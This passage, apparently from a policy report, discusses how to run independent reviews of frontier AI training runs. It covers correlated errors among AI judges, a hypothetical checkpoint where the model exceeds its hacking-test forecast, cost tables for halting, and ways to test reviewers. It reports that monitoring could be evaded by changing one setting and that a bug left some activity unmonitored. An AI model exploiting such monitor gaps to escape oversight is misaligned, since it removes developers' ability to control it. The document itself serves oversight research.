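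| Reviewers | Unacceptable runs caught | Acceptable runs flagged | Passed runs that are unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 10% | 1.7% |
| Two independent; either can flag | 91% | 19% | 0.6% |
| Two independent; both must flag | 49% | 1% | 2.6% |
| Two with the same blind spots; either can flag | 70% | 19% | 1.9% |

As in the earlier two-reviewer example, letting either reviewer flag a run catches more unacceptable runs but causes more false stops. Requiring both to agree nearly eliminates false stops but lets through more than half of the unacceptable runs.

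In the last row, the second reviewer misses everything the first one misses but raises false alarms of their own. The company pays for two reviews and has almost twice as many false stops. Yet a run that passes both reviews is slightly more likely to be unacceptable than a run that passes a single review, because the same 15 unacceptable runs get through alongside fewer acceptable ones.

Shared blind spots are a particular danger when the reviewers are AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

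effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With *k* = 9 and *φ* = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise that above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. Judging sentences is very different from judging safety, but a unanimous verdict from nine models is clearly much weaker evidence than it looks.

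Using models from different companies may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The problem could also get worse, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

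People share blind spots too, especially if they all read the same documents. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that an AI judge misses defects when the evidence for them lies outside what it can see, and a human team would have the same trouble. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that it relied only on the company's own report and was "relatively lightweight". A second team with the same report could have found mistakes in its reasoning, but not facts that Anthropic had left out.

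Team B should therefore choose its own evidence and write down its verdict before reading Team A's. It should also have no large financial ties to the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. An investment partner like Accenture is a poor choice for the second, independent opinion, even if its work is good.

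### A hard case at a checkpoint

Six months into the run, and three weeks into reinforcement learning, the company has spent $1.05 billion. It needs another $200 million to finish, which would bring the total to exactly P50, so Team A has no concerns about cost.

The model's abilities are more worrying. A saved copy scores 74 on the hacking test, above both the forecast of 60 and the safeguard threshold of 70. The company has built a monitor to catch dangerous actions during training and filters to block misuse after release, but nobody has tested either on a model this strong. Managers also expect a rival to release a similar model in three weeks.

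The managers want to go ahead because the model has behaved well so far and must pass a separate gate before release. They also argue that attackers will get much the same help anyway once the rival's model is out. Time also matters commercially. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

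Team A can question some of this, because rivals' releases also slip and investors don't always punish caution. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced its pretraining delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026), although one day's price can move for many reasons.

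The engineers suggest a compromise in which training continues with the monitor switched on and no internet connection. This would avoid any delay and would be a good solution if the monitor worked, but untested monitors often fail to catch some activity. Charnock and colleagues describe a three-week exercise in which one METR researcher probed part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Changing a single setting could disguise where a model's activity came from, and a bug had left some activity unmonitored.

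The case for delay is that the company planned its safeguards for a model that would score 60. A short halt would let the reviewers test those safeguards on the model that exists. But a halt without a clear end could drag on. When OpenAI paused training in September, it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which doesn't specify a test or a date.

To apply the stopping rule, Team A needs some estimates, all of them invented:

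- A flag alone would suggest a 2.7 percent chance of severe harm, but because the model has behaved well, Team A lowers this to 1 percent. The expected harm is therefore $1 billion.
- Safeguards that work would prevent 60 percent of it. The chance that they work is 50 percent now, and would be 90 percent after two weeks of testing and repairs.
- The safeguards add $40 million to the cost of finishing the run, and the two-week delay costs another $100 million.
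- Misuse after release accounts for 40 percent of the expected harm. If the rival releases on time, the company's safeguards prevent none of that part.

| Option | Expected harm plus costs if the rival is late | If the rival is on time |
|---|---|---|
| Go | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Go with conditions, using untested safeguards | $740 million | $860 million |
| Two-week delay, then conditions | $600 million | $816 million |

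Delay is the best option in both cases. The rival's release makes it less valuable but doesn't reverse the decision, because most of the expected harm comes from accidents inside the company, which a rival's model doesn't prevent. If the rival releases on time, delay is best when the chance of severe harm is above about 0.7 percent. Between 0.2 and 0.7 percent, Team A should choose conditions, and below 0.2 percent it should let the run continue unchanged.

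The result depends heavily on the 50 percent chance that the safeguards already work. If the company had tested and repaired them before this checkpoint and raised that chance to 90 percent, continuing with conditions would have been the best choice and the run would have lost no time. A company that wants to avoid delays should therefore test its safeguards against a stronger model than it expects to build.

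Team A orders a 14-day halt. In that time the company must fix any weaknesses it can find, and then the reviewers will make 20 attempts to get a dangerous action past the monitor. The monitor passes if it catches at least 18. A monitor that really catches 95 percent of attempts would pass about 92 percent of the time, while one that catches only 70 percent would pass about 4 percent of the time. If the monitor passes, training resumes with it switched on. If it fails, or the test isn't finished in time, the run stays halted and a regulator who did not order the halt decides what happens next. Before the release gate, the company must also show that its filters block known methods of misuse.

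### What to record

Nobody can judge later whether Team A was right unless it writes down what it knew and expected at the time.

| Record | Entry for the invented run |
|---|---|
| Forecasts | Score of 60 on the hacking test; P50 cost of $1.25 billion; 1 percent chance of severe harm |
| Findings | Score of 74; safeguards untested; one reviewer puts the chance of harm at 3 percent |
| Conditions | Monitor switched on until training ends; Team A checks it weekly |
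| Overrides | None so far; any entry must name the person who overruled the reviewers and give the reason |
| Stops | One halt of 14 days, with its expected and actual cost |
| Outcomes | Final cost and test scores; incidents after 6, 12 and 24 months |

The record should include disagreements, such as METR's view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. It should also list any evidence the reviewers could not publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know how much of the argument is missing.

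### Why outcomes alone will take too long

Suppose reviews cut the rate of bad outcomes in half, from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. The standard formula for the number of runs needed in each group, with and without review, is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With *p*₁ = 0.05 and *p*₂ = 0.025, *n* is about 900. If companies finished 20 frontier models a year, collecting both groups would take 90 years. Rarer harms would take even longer, because telling 1 percent from 0.5 percent requires about 4,700 runs in each group.

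A compulsory scheme would also have no unreviewed runs for comparison, and if a stopped run never resumes, no one can tell whether stopping it was a mistake. Results arrive slowly even in Norway. The country has put more than 300 projects through its scheme since 2000, according to Klakegg, but had only 45 later evaluations by late 2025.

### Faster ways to test the reviewers

One faster method is to plant faults. A regulator could give reviewers a copy of a model with a hidden flaw, or a safety case with an important result removed, and see whether they notice. It would need about 90 planted faults per team, a tenth of the 900 runs, to distinguish a team that catches 70 percent of faults from one that catches 50 percent. But the catch rate depends on the type of fault. The investigator that Sheshadri and colleagues tested succeeded more than 80 percent of the time, with the best tool, on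 models that had learned their faults from written descriptions, but did far worse on models that had learned from examples. A regulator should plant several kinds of fault and include some models with none, to count false alarms.

Forecasts can also be scored within months. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. In this example, a reviewer who gave a 10 percent chance to a score above 70 would get 0.81, and one who gave it 40 percent would get 0.36. Twenty runs a year with 12 forecasts each would supply 240 scores. The reviewers' average should be lower than that of someone who always forecasts the historical rate. Otherwise, they are no better than Norway's forecasters at telling risky projects from safe ones.

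A third method is to have a second team repeat some reviews. If Team A finds 12 faults, Team B finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8, or 15. Together they found 14, so they probably missed about one. If only 4 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 30, and they would probably have missed about 12. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the teams search independently, so teams with shared blind spots will underestimate how much they missed.

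Preparing for a second review can itself uncover missed evidence. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first search missed some test records. Staff noticed the omission only while gathering files for METR, and the missed records contained the fourth break-in. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

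### Signs that a review has become a formality

An empty review can still produce long reports and hold regular meetings. These are better signs of trouble:

- Reviewers never flag anything. If they should flag 13 percent of runs, 30 passes in a row would happen by chance only about 1.5 percent of the time.
- The company chooses which model they examine. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about a company's best-behaved system and miss a riskier one elsewhere.
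- The company changes the model's tools or filters after the review, and nobody checks whether the verdict still holds.
- Reviewers rely on the company's summary and never ask for the underlying records.
- Their report arrives after the decision.
- Conditions have no deadline, or the company decides for itself that it has met them.
- Managers give the same reason for every override, such as a rival's release.
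- The second team always agrees with the first and has always read its report beforehand.
- Reviewers miss planted faults, and the regulator neither changes their methods nor replaces them.
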